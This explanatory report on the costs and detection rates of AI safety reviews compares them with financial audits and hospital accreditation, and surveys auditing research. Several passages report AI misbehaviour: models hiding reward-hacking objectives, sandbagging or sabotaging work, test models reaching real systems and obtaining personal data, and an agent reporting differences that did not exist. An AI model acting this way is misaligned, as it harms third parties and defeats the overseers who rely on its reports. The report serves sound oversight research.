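Answering reviewers' questions could be a greater burden on staff after an incident, because the people who can best explain what happened are often also trying to stop it from happening again. OpenAI's own inquiry was still going on while the outsiders asked their questions. Embedded evaluators could add to this burden, since they can talk to staff all year, but each conversation might be shorter because they wouldn't need the company's systems explained every time.

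### Delay

In May 2026 Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion, or about $900 million a week.

Anthropic's stock-offering documents now allow a better estimate. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure required before a company sells shares to the public, on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. An accountant must audit the annual figures in such a filing, but not the half-year ones. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites Bloomberg for that quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.

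If Anthropic released a model a week late, customers would keep paying for the models it already sells. It would lose only the extra revenue from the new model, less the cost of running it. Suppose the new model would raise Anthropic's weekly revenue of $1.3 billion by 5%, or $65 million, and half of that would go on computing. A week's delay would then cost about $33 million, and the $100 million hold in the worked example would last about three weeks. Some of the loss may be temporary, since a customer who would have signed a year's contract this week may sign it next week instead.

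A review may not delay the launch at all, for example if testing takes ten days while the developer needs two weeks to prepare its servers and documentation. To measure delay, the developer would need to record the date when everything except the review was ready. It could estimate the cost of each day's delay by giving the new model to a random group of customers a week early and comparing their spending with everyone else's.

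A week's delay can also cost more than a week's revenue. Suppose all of a company's growth depends on its next model, so that a week's delay pushes every later week's revenue back by a week. Over the following year, the company gets one extra week at today's revenue and misses one week at the revenue it would have reached by the end of the year, so it loses the difference between the two. If revenue doubles over the year from $1.3 billion a week, the loss is $1.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, and if it kept growing at that rate for a year, the loss would be more than $4 billion.

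This is close to a worst case, because growth also comes from sales staff, new customers and improvements to existing products. Delaying training could come closer to that worst case than delaying release, because later models often build on the delayed one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic put off the main training of a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

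The Indian Express reports a similar warning, that Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in these documents, so the warnings are weak evidence about the size of the loss. They do describe the main way the loss could become large, which is that customers who switch to a rival during the delay might not come back.

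A pause in training can also leave chips idle. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $340 million a week, and it can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. A pause that idled a tenth of that capacity would waste about $34 million a week. The company may be able to avoid much of this by using the chips to serve customers or run other experiments.

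### False alarms

False alarms cost an average of $4.9 million per review in the worked example, almost half as much as the review itself. A developer that budgets only for staff and computing would miss this cost.

Some false alarms don't lead to a hold and only waste the time of the people who check them. The AI agent, for example, reported non-existent differences between transcripts to the Hugging Face investigators. Safeguards can also raise false alarms. Analysing a cyberattack can look a lot like planning one, so OpenAI's classifiers for spotting hackers hindered the investigators until OpenAI switched the classifiers off.

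A developer could count false alarms by asking a second person to reproduce the problem each warning describes. If she can't, the warning may have been false, or she may have lacked the skill or time. So the count will be too high unless someone investigates a sample of the failed attempts more thoroughly.

False alarms are easiest to overlook when they change the product instead of the launch date. If a tester wrongly concludes that a model reveals too much about viruses, the developer might train it to refuse more questions about them. The model still launches on time, but it is less useful to a microbiology student, and the developer might never hear about her problem.

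### Leaks and accidents

Safety reviewers need access to things that attackers want to steal. In March 2026 an attacker got into a system that a METR researcher had left reachable from the internet, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The researcher had put it behind a login page, but the program, which an AI had largely written, silently stopped checking who was logging in.

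METR (2026) explains that the attacker asked an AI agent on the system for its API key, the code that lets a program use a company's models. The attacker then used METR's credits for about three weeks. Those credits would have cost about $600,000 had the developer not supplied them for free, which is more than the Hugging Face investigation used.

The key worked only for models that were already public. A leak of an unreleased model's weights, or of a working method for getting past its biology safeguards, could do far more damage, and the victims might have no connection to either company. One theft of credits isn't enough to estimate how likely such a leak is. A developer could estimate the chance from security tests of its auditors' systems, or ask an insurer what it would charge to cover the risk.

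The cost of precautions is easier to estimate, though precautions also cause some information to be lost. The Hugging Face investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of those quotes in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

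Tests can also cause harm directly. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-offering documents that an outside testing partner had mistakenly left models connected to the internet during hacking tests. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained someone's personal data. Developers can make this kind of mistake in their own tests too. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself. In both cases, much of the harm fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part.

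### Review as a share of spending

Even a rough comparison with total spending is possible only for Anthropic. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and the planned $200 million a year for embedded evaluation would be 1.6% of that. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $17 billion (revenue of $16.3 billion plus an operating loss of $693 million), and half a year of the planned spending would be about 0.6% of that. A single legal settlement in 2025 cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, more than the minimum it expects to invest in embedded evaluation over five years.

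These percentages compare planned spending with past spending, and they leave out internal reviewers, other outside auditors and all costs of delay. Anthropic's total spending on review could be several times higher. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research and described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

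No developer appears to publish how many people review its models, how many hours other staff spend helping the reviewers, or how much it pays for each outside audit. Developers also don't seem to publish how many days their reviews add to launches or how many warnings turn out to be false. A developer could keep most of these records without revealing anything about its models. It would need a timesheet code for review work, the date each model was otherwise ready for release, and a note of what became of each warning.

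## Does spending on compliance show that risk has fallen?

Suppose a developer reported that it had spent $50 million last year on meeting safety rules. That sum is its compliance cost, which is what an organisation spends to meet a rule or standard and to show that it has met it. The figure would not show whether the company's models had become less dangerous. The money pays for tests, meetings and reports, some of which find faults that somebody then repairs, and those repairs vary widely in how much harm they avert.

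In the formula for the value of a review, C is the money spent, p·d·a is the average number of serious faults repaired per model, and p·d·a·L is the harm averted. The formula leaves out the number of activities, though that is probably the easiest of the four quantities to count.

Spending on compliance can rise without reducing risk. Suppose a law requires a risk report before each release. A developer assigns ten people to the report for a month, spends $300,000 and files it on time. The report covers hacking and biology carefully, but nobody tested the model in Hungarian, and it will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen to anyone who asks in that language. The next year, the legislature requires two reports per release, which doubles the spending but leaves the fault in place.

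A developer can complete every test on its list and still miss a whole type of risk. People used to assume that a model that only produced text could not carry out a project with many steps. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT got such a model to do this by running several copies of it together. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that no internal audit had foreseen this risk or tested for it.

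A cheap check can also prevent a lot of harm. The attacker who used about $600,000 of METR's credits got in through a broken login page. Anyone who tried the page without a password would probably have noticed the fault within a minute. At $50 a time, a weekly check would cost $2,600 a year. The right check is easy to pick in hindsight, and METR would have had to pay for many others that found nothing. But even a hundred weekly checks at that price would have cost $260,000 a year, less than the stolen credits were worth.

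### Cost estimates for AI audits

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered whether the law should require independent evaluations of AI systems. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises what companies and other groups told it about the cost. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group called the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Protofect said costs vary widely with the size of the company, the complexity of its data and the importance of AI to its product.

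These views are compatible because a $300,000 audit is trivial for a frontier developer but could ruin a start-up with five employees. The Chamber's figure looks low for an investigation of a frontier model, since the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of computing alone.

The company Hugging Face also sent comments, which said the cost of an audit depends on the resources an auditor uses, namely technical expertise, legal expertise, knowledge of how people will use the system, data and computing. None of these estimates includes the amount of harm an audit would avert, so a legislator can't use them to decide whether an audit is worth requiring.

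Whether a $300,000 audit is worth the money depends on the losses it could prevent. With the worked example's $5 billion loss and 80% chance of a successful repair, and ignoring delay, the audit would pay for itself if it found a serious fault in one model in about 13,000. If a small company used AI to sort customer complaints, and the worst likely fault would cost $1 million, the audit would have to find such a fault in more than one system in three to break even, assuming the same chance of repair.

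NTIA also passes on suggestions for making audits cheaper. One is a board that sets standards so that each auditor doesn't have to develop her own, which could save money without making audits less thorough. Another is to let auditors ask specific questions instead of giving them all the underlying data. This would reduce leaks as well as costs, but an auditor may miss anything she doesn't think to ask about. The Hugging Face investigators twice received incomplete data because of the way OpenAI had searched for it.

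### Financial controls after Enron

To find out whether compliance spending reduces harm, researchers need to compare organisations that had to spend the money with similar ones that did not. AI rules are too new to allow many such comparisons, but American accounting rules have allowed them for about 20 years.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year. These are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that the employee who approves an invoice can't also pay it. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine the controls too, but companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands are exempt. Companies just above and just below that line should otherwise be much alike, so a difference between them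 probably comes from the auditor requirement.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the line to study the rule's early effects. Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the act, reports his estimate that the rule raised audit fees by 86% in 2004. For an average firm in his comparison, worth about $135 million, the increase was about $528,000.

Coates and Srinivasan cite an estimate that Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in the first year. Surveys found that costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year, as companies and auditors learned how to do the work, and by about another quarter after regulators simplified the audits in 2007.

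More recent figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) covers 98 companies that lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies were paying their auditors to help them prepare. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all companies.

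It also had to infer the cost from total audit fees, because auditors don't bill separately for this work. Companies often don't record the time their staff spend answering auditors' questions, and the cost of AI reviews is hard to measure for the same reason.

One company director told GAO that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while their fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The director blamed the auditors' regulator for demanding more documentation. Officials at the regulator said the standard had not changed since 2007. Neither side told GAO how many more errors the auditors caught in the extra 5,000 hours.

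The evidence on benefits is mixed. Iliev found that section 404 led companies to report their earnings more conservatively. In particular, they counted less income that they had not yet received in cash, which is the income managers can most easily overstate. But he also found that the rule lowered the market value of small firms overall, so investors seem to have thought its costs to those firms exceeded its benefits.

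Jenny McCallen and colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, made a similar comparison for 2004 to 2015. Companies that had to hire the auditor paid 50% more in audit fees. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that these companies' accounts were more reliable, as measured by unusual accruals (income and costs booked before any cash moves) or restatements (corrections to accounts already published). The early improvement may not have lasted. However, only 2% or 3% of companies about this size restate their accounts in a typical year, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

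Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, reached a more favourable result by estimating what the exemption cost as well as what it saved. The exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of them reported that their weak controls were fine and didn't fix them. Ge and colleagues estimate that this reduced operating performance by $719 million, almost twice the savings.

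They also estimate that misreporting delayed a $935 million fall in market value. Adding this to the $719 million would be wrong, because the fall came anyway. Investors who bought shares in the meantime paid too much, and the people who sold to them gained.

A drop in the number of problems auditors report doesn't prove that risk has fallen either. Coates and Srinivasan note that auditors gave 16.9% of companies a bad opinion on their controls in 2005 and only 2.4% in 2010. Companies may have repaired their controls, or auditors may have checked them less carefully. Regulators suspected that companies had become less attentive in those years, and from 2010 they pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly. McCallen and colleagues found that the extra cost of compliance, which had shrunk in 2009 and 2010, then rose again.

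This evidence is strongest for small companies, because the act applied to every large company at once, leaving researchers with no comparison group. Small companies also pay the most relative to their size. A frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford a $219,000 fee, and its faults could hurt far more people, so the results for small companies are a poor guide to whether it should buy an audit.

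### Accreditation and inspection of hospitals

Researchers can measure harm more directly in hospitals, by counting deaths. A US hospital must pass an inspection to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It can pay a private organisation, usually the Joint Commission, to accredit it, or have a state agency inspect it.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used about 4.2 million Medicare admissions and adjusted for differences among patients and among hospitals.

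| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, 15 medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, 6 types of surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Lam and colleagues tested four outcomes, so they set a stricter threshold than usual for statistical significance. Only the difference in readmissions for medical conditions met it. They concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality.

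That is a fair reading of their test, but the data don't show that accreditation is useless. The difference in deaths from medical conditions could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, with the middle of that range at four deaths per 1,000 patients. But accredited hospitals also tend to be larger and more urban, and the adjustments may not have removed all the effects of those differences.

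The study also can't show what inspection itself achieves, because both groups had inspections. It estimates the marginal value of private accreditation over a state inspection. A hospital that nobody inspected might do much worse than hospitals in either group.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a Joint Commission inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. This design avoids comparing different kinds of hospital. The inspectors stay for a few days and arrive without warning, so the two groups of patients should have been about equally ill, and the records suggest they were.

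Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections. The plausible range is wide, from about 25 to 540 fewer deaths. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% for inspection weeks and 6.41% for other weeks.

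A hospital normally stays accredited between inspections, so its certificate was the same in all seven weeks. The improvement probably came from a change in how the staff behaved, and it disappeared when the inspectors left. Nobody knows which behaviour mattered. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections, deaths after cardiac arrest or the other safety measures they looked at.

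Supporters of accreditation can cite a much larger literature. Pellegrini (2019) criticises the study by Lam and colleagues in a column for the American College of Surgeons. He counts 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. He argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve.

Judging accreditation by whether hospitals follow procedures can make the test too easy. Lam and colleagues note that much of the earlier research measured hospital procedures, many of which the Joint Commission itself emphasises and checks. If inspectors check whether nurses fill in a form, accredited hospitals will probably fill in more forms, whether or not patients are safer.

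The results are more mixed for patients' health. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, includes 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five did not, and none found harm overall. Every study that found lower mortality examined either one American scheme or one Danish scheme. Some of these studies compared hospitals that met the accreditor's standards well with hospitals that met them poorly. A well-run hospital may have both better compliance and fewer deaths without one causing the other.

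### How a passed audit can raise risk

A passed audit lowers the chance that a model is faulty, but can also lead people to take more risks with the model. In the worked example, 2% of models have a serious fault, and the auditor finds half of them. Among the models she passes, about 1.1% are faulty. Customers who assume that a passed model is safe may drop their own checks or give it more dangerous work. If that triples the loss from a fault, from $5 billion to $15 billion, the average loss is $159 million for a model that passed, compared with $100 million for an unaudited one. A pass still lowers the average loss if the loss from a fault rises to less than about twice its original size.

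Auditors sometimes pass organisations that are in trouble. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had criticised the controls of 34% of these companies in time. They had given the other 66% a favourable opinion, which they revised only after the problem became public.

Coates and Srinivasan recount that, during the financial crisis, Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March. They also cite research that found auditors could not predict which banks were weak, although short sellers, who bet on share prices falling, could. These cases are evidence that auditors missed problems, but they don't show that clean reports created false confidence. That would require evidence that investors took bigger risks because of the reports.

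AI audits may be especially prone to this problem because models change so quickly. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. An audit done before those changes would have tested a different product from the one customers were using afterwards. They also warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", which makes a company look careful without making it so. A company might want the certificate mainly as protection from blame.

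Defenders of reporting rules can argue that even a weak audit leaves records that help people find problems later. For example, a developer that never tested its model in Hungarian would still have filed a list of the languages it did test. A researcher who read the list could notice that Hungarian was missing and test the model in it.

Evidence from accounting offers some support for this. Coates and Srinivasan report that companies that disclosed weak controls under section 404 later had more restatements and enforcement actions. Lenders responded by relying less on those companies' accounts when they wrote loan contracts. GAO cites a study of 127 frauds, in 36 of which auditors had reported serious control weaknesses beforehand. Companies with such a report were also more likely to have a fraud discovered within three years.

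But a record helps only if it is specific and somebody reads it in time. A vague record such as "We tested the model extensively" would not have helped the researcher. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, a court-appointed examiner found that its auditor had known about transactions that made the bank look smaller and less indebted, and hadn't questioned them. Records can limit the damage from a fault that causes many small losses over several years, but they do much less about a fault that causes one catastrophe, except to help prevent the next.

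### Can companies automate compliance?

Companies have invested heavily in AI and other software for section 404 work, according to GAO. Financial executives told the agency that this raises costs at first, because the auditor has to test the new system as well as the accounts. The executives and the consulting firm Protiviti expect savings later, and Protiviti also expects fewer errors. GAO gives no measurements of whether automated controls catch as many problems as manual ones.

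The effect of automation probably depends on which compliance tasks a company automates. Suppose a rule requires a developer to check that two people approved each change to a model's safeguards. An employee might check 50 changes out of 10,000, while a program could check them all for less money and would detect a larger share of the violations.

Writing a risk report can reveal gaps in testing. An engineer who has to list the languages she tested may notice that Hungarian is missing. If an AI system wrote a fluent paragraph about "multilingual testing" from the same records, nobody would have a reason to check which languages were left out. The company would save the engineer's time but lose a chance to find the gap.

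Reports may also get longer as they become cheaper to produce. A developer that can produce a 120-page report for almost nothing can easily file 400 pages, but a regulator with one person to read them will take more than three times as long or skip most of them. That person could have an AI system summarise the report, though the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that she would need to check the summary. The regulator would then bear some of the costs that the developer saved, and those costs wouldn't appear in the developer's accounts.

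## How can we tell how many problems a reviewer catches?

Judging a review by the faults it finds, rather than by what it costs, requires knowing how many faults were present. The detection rate is the number found divided by the number present. Suppose a reviewer reports 12 serious faults in a model's safeguards. Her detection rate is 80% if the safeguards had 15 serious faults, but only 10% if they had 120. Her report doesn't include the total, so we can't calculate the rate from it alone.

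A fall in the count is just as ambiguous, as it was for auditors of financial controls. The attack success rate, the share of a tester's attempts that get a forbidden answer, has a similar problem. A rate of 5% could mean that the model is fairly safe or that the attacks were weak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the conditions under which these rates count as measurements of a system's safety.

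To estimate the detection rate, someone has to learn about the faults that the reviewer missed. The most direct way to do this is to plant the faults.

### Planting known faults

A developer could make 40 copies of a model, train a serious fault into 20 of them, and give all 40 in random order to a reviewer who doesn't know which are faulty. Suppose she finds the fault in 9 of the 20 faulty copies and wrongly flags 1 of the 20 clean ones. Her detection rate is 45% and her false-alarm rate is 5%. With only 20 faulty copies, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%, but even 23% is above the 19% at which the review in the worked example broke even.

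The clean copies matter because a reviewer who flagged every model would otherwise get a perfect score. Security teams can use the same method on ordinary software. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes proposals to plant vulnerabilities and see what share of them testers find.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this on a language model in 2025. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain that the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it recommended films in answers about unrelated topics because it had learned that reward models give such answers higher scores. It had also learned not to reveal the objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart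 and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*.

Access seems to have mattered a great deal in this game. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when AI agents later played it, tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning. Outside auditors who can only chat with a model don't have these tools.

Three of the four teams found the fault, but they were all looking for the same fault in the same model, so 75% is not a useful estimate of the detection rate. The game included no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms. The same teams also can't repeat the game now that they know the answer.

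AI agents can play the game as often as researchers like, since each run starts fresh. Anthropic's agent won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled their findings. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic used the original game to develop the agent as well as to test it. Another agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models, but a person had to read through many suspicious conversations to pick out the real problems.

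### Blind tests in 2025 and 2026

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute ran a harder game that included clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging, which means hiding abilities during a test. After 160 person-hours, the team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three clean models as sandbagging. The researchers then gave the team another 80 hours and let it train the models, and the team classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

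Training on a single worked example of the task was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the clean models too, so the team couldn't reliably use it to tell which models were sandbagging. A developer might therefore be able to fix sandbagging without being able to detect it. Taylor and colleagues do not give a detection rate, because they had one team of auditors and only ten models, including five from a practice game.

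Auditors did much better in a test at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. They added two clean models. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who studied the results classified all five models correctly within two hours.

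The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A developer that read only the summaries would have missed the other two, even though they were not trying to hide. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations with both, but these were lost among thousands of others until the human read the highest-scoring ones.

These results differ so much partly because some faults were harder to detect than others. A reviewer has a different detection rate for each kind of fault, and each rate depends on how much time and access she has.

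AuditBench lets researchers measure some of this variation. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool. The average across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but the researchers used different methods to instil them and to train the models not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might do better.

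Better tools can raise these success rates quickly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a tool that raised the investigator's success rate from 42–44% to 83–91%. But the test covered only models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, and such models are easier to audit.

A planted fault may also fail to work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with one of the other six may not have missed much. Anyone who plants faults should confirm that they work before counting misses.

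The most informative test of human auditors so far comes from Redwood Research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions and contained 33 planted flaws in total. The 22 pieces of research were assigned at random to 25 auditors, who did 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, a full log of the work, help from AI models and permission to run their own experiments.

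The auditors fully identified a planted flaw only 17% of the time and missed it completely 74% of the time. They were not much better at judging whether research was sabotaged. Across random pairs of one sabotaged and one honest piece of research, auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

The best AI models probably did somewhat better, even though they could not run experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully identified 26%. With so few experiments, these leads over the humans could be luck.

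False alarms would make such audits hard to use, because a developer could not hold up a project every time an auditor was suspicious. About half the research in the test was sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% were sabotaged, about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false.

In late 2026, auditors can catch a model that misbehaves openly if a person reads the evidence, but they miss most faults that someone has deliberately hidden. Many real faults are accidents that nobody has tried to hide, and auditors may catch a much larger share of those. Planted faults can't settle this, because whoever plants them decides how hard they are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, while Taylor and colleagues suspect that some of theirs may be harder.

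### Repeating a sample of reviews

A developer can also learn about missed faults without planting any. It could pick one review in ten at random and have a second team repeat it without seeing the first team's report. If the second team finds 25 faults and the first team found 20 of them, the first team's estimated detection rate is 80%.

The second team should ideally have more time or skill than the first, and a different background, because the first team's score will be too high if both teams miss the same problems. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, partly because developers who work separately can end up with blind spots. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

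Repeating a review can find many more faults. When Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for a partial diagnosis, a single human audit scored 21.9% on average. Combining the best findings of two audits raised the score to 33.9%, and combining those of all the audits of the same research (three to six) raised it to 47.0%. Achieving these gains would require someone to tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones, which would be difficult in practice.

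### Estimating what both teams missed

Two overlapping reviews also make it possible to estimate how many faults both teams missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch more. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose inside reviewers find 40 faults in a model and outside auditors find 25, and 20 of these are the same.

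| | Auditors found | Auditors missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside reviewers found | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Inside reviewers missed | 5 | 5 (estimated) | 10 (estimated) |
| Total | 25 | 25 (estimated) | 50 (estimated) |

The inside reviewers found 20 of the auditors' 25 faults, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the faults, their 40 faults are 80% of the total, so the total is 50. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 40 × 25 / 20 = 50. The teams found 45 different faults between them (40 + 25 − 20), so they both missed about 5. The auditors found 25 of the estimated 50, or 50%.

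The estimate is less precise than it looks. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend giving a range instead of a single number. For this example, a common approximation gives a total of up to about 56, so 0 to 11 faults could remain.

The method also assumes that every fault is equally likely to turn up, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes. Suppose the model has another 30 faults that appear only in Hungarian, and nobody on either team speaks Hungarian. The two teams' findings stay the same, so the formula still gives 50, but the real total is 80. The teams have missed 35 faults instead of 5, and the inside reviewers have found 50% of the faults instead of 80%.

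Even partly shared blind spots can cause this error. If there were 80 faults and the teams worked independently, we would expect about 12 or 13 faults to be found by both (40 × 25 / 80). They share 20 because both tend to find the easy ones, and this extra overlap makes the formula's answer too low.

The Redwood test shows how large this effect can be, since Shenoy and colleagues knew how many flaws there were. On average, four or five auditors had a chance to find each flaw, and an auditor missed it 74% of the time. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and the auditors had worked independently, about 8 of the 33 would have been missed by all of them, but 16 were. Comparing human audits would not reveal those 16 flaws. AI auditors fully identified a few of them, so it helps to compare reviewers who are as different as possible.

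The formula can also overestimate the total. If the inside reviewers concentrate on biology and the auditors on hacking, they may find only 5 of the same faults, and the estimated total rises to 200. Both teams therefore need to search the same areas, and someone has to decide consistently when two reports describe the same fault.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program or document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). The estimate helps them decide whether to inspect again. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* points out that few studies have compared these estimates with the real number of faults. One that did, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models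 to control software inspections*, concluded that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. An AI developer with two teams should therefore treat an estimate of 50 as a minimum.

### Assigning reviews at random

A randomised comparison measures what a review changes, not only what it finds.

Suppose a developer makes 400 changes to its safeguards in a year. Every change gets the usual internal review, and the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to send it to an outside auditor as well. Six months after launch, the developer counts how many changes in each group turned out to have a serious fault. If 20% did without the auditor and 10% did with her, she has halved the share of changes that go out with a serious fault. With about 200 changes in each group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting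 a difference that large.

This comparison works for small, frequent decisions but not for major releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one release every 110 days, so 400 releases would take 120 years. The comparison can also underestimate the auditor's value. If she finds a weakness in one safeguard and the developer fixes it in all of them, the other group improves too.

Random assignment also allows a fair comparison of reviewers. Without it, a developer might give its best reviewer the most dangerous models, where faults are hard to find, and her record would look worse than her colleagues'. Researchers have used randomised trials to study inspectors and auditors in other industries, but AI developers don't seem to have published any such trials of their own reviews.

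### Introducing a review in stages

A developer that wants every team to have a new review eventually can still learn about the review's effect by introducing it in random order. For example, a developer with six product teams could draw lots to decide which team starts next, add one team every two months, and compare the teams that have the review with those still waiting.

Suppose users once found 10 faults a month in each team's products. The number falls to 6 for teams with the review and to 8 for teams still waiting for it, perhaps because all the teams have started using a better model. The review then accounts for a drop of 2 faults a month, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute all 4 to it.

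With only six teams, one unusual team could distort the result. Teams may also start fixing problems before their review begins, which makes the review look less useful than it is. And a new review often brings better record-keeping, so the number of recorded faults might rise even while the real number falls. The developer should start keeping the same records for every team before the first team's review begins.

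### Tracing incidents back to past reviews

After something goes wrong, investigators can look up what the reviewers did about the fault that caused it. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents in a year:

- In four of them, the fault appeared after the review, when somebody updated the model.
- In three, the fault was there but the reviewers never tested for it.
- In two, they tested for it and missed it.
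- In one, they warned about it and management released the model anyway.

The reviewers missed five faults that they could have found. The first four incidents are a reason to review updates, and the last is a failure to act on a warning. In the value formula, that failure lowers a, the chance that a warning leads to a working repair, rather than the detection rate d. If OpenAI staff warned about the models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, as the New York Times reported, that incident was also a failure to act on a warning.

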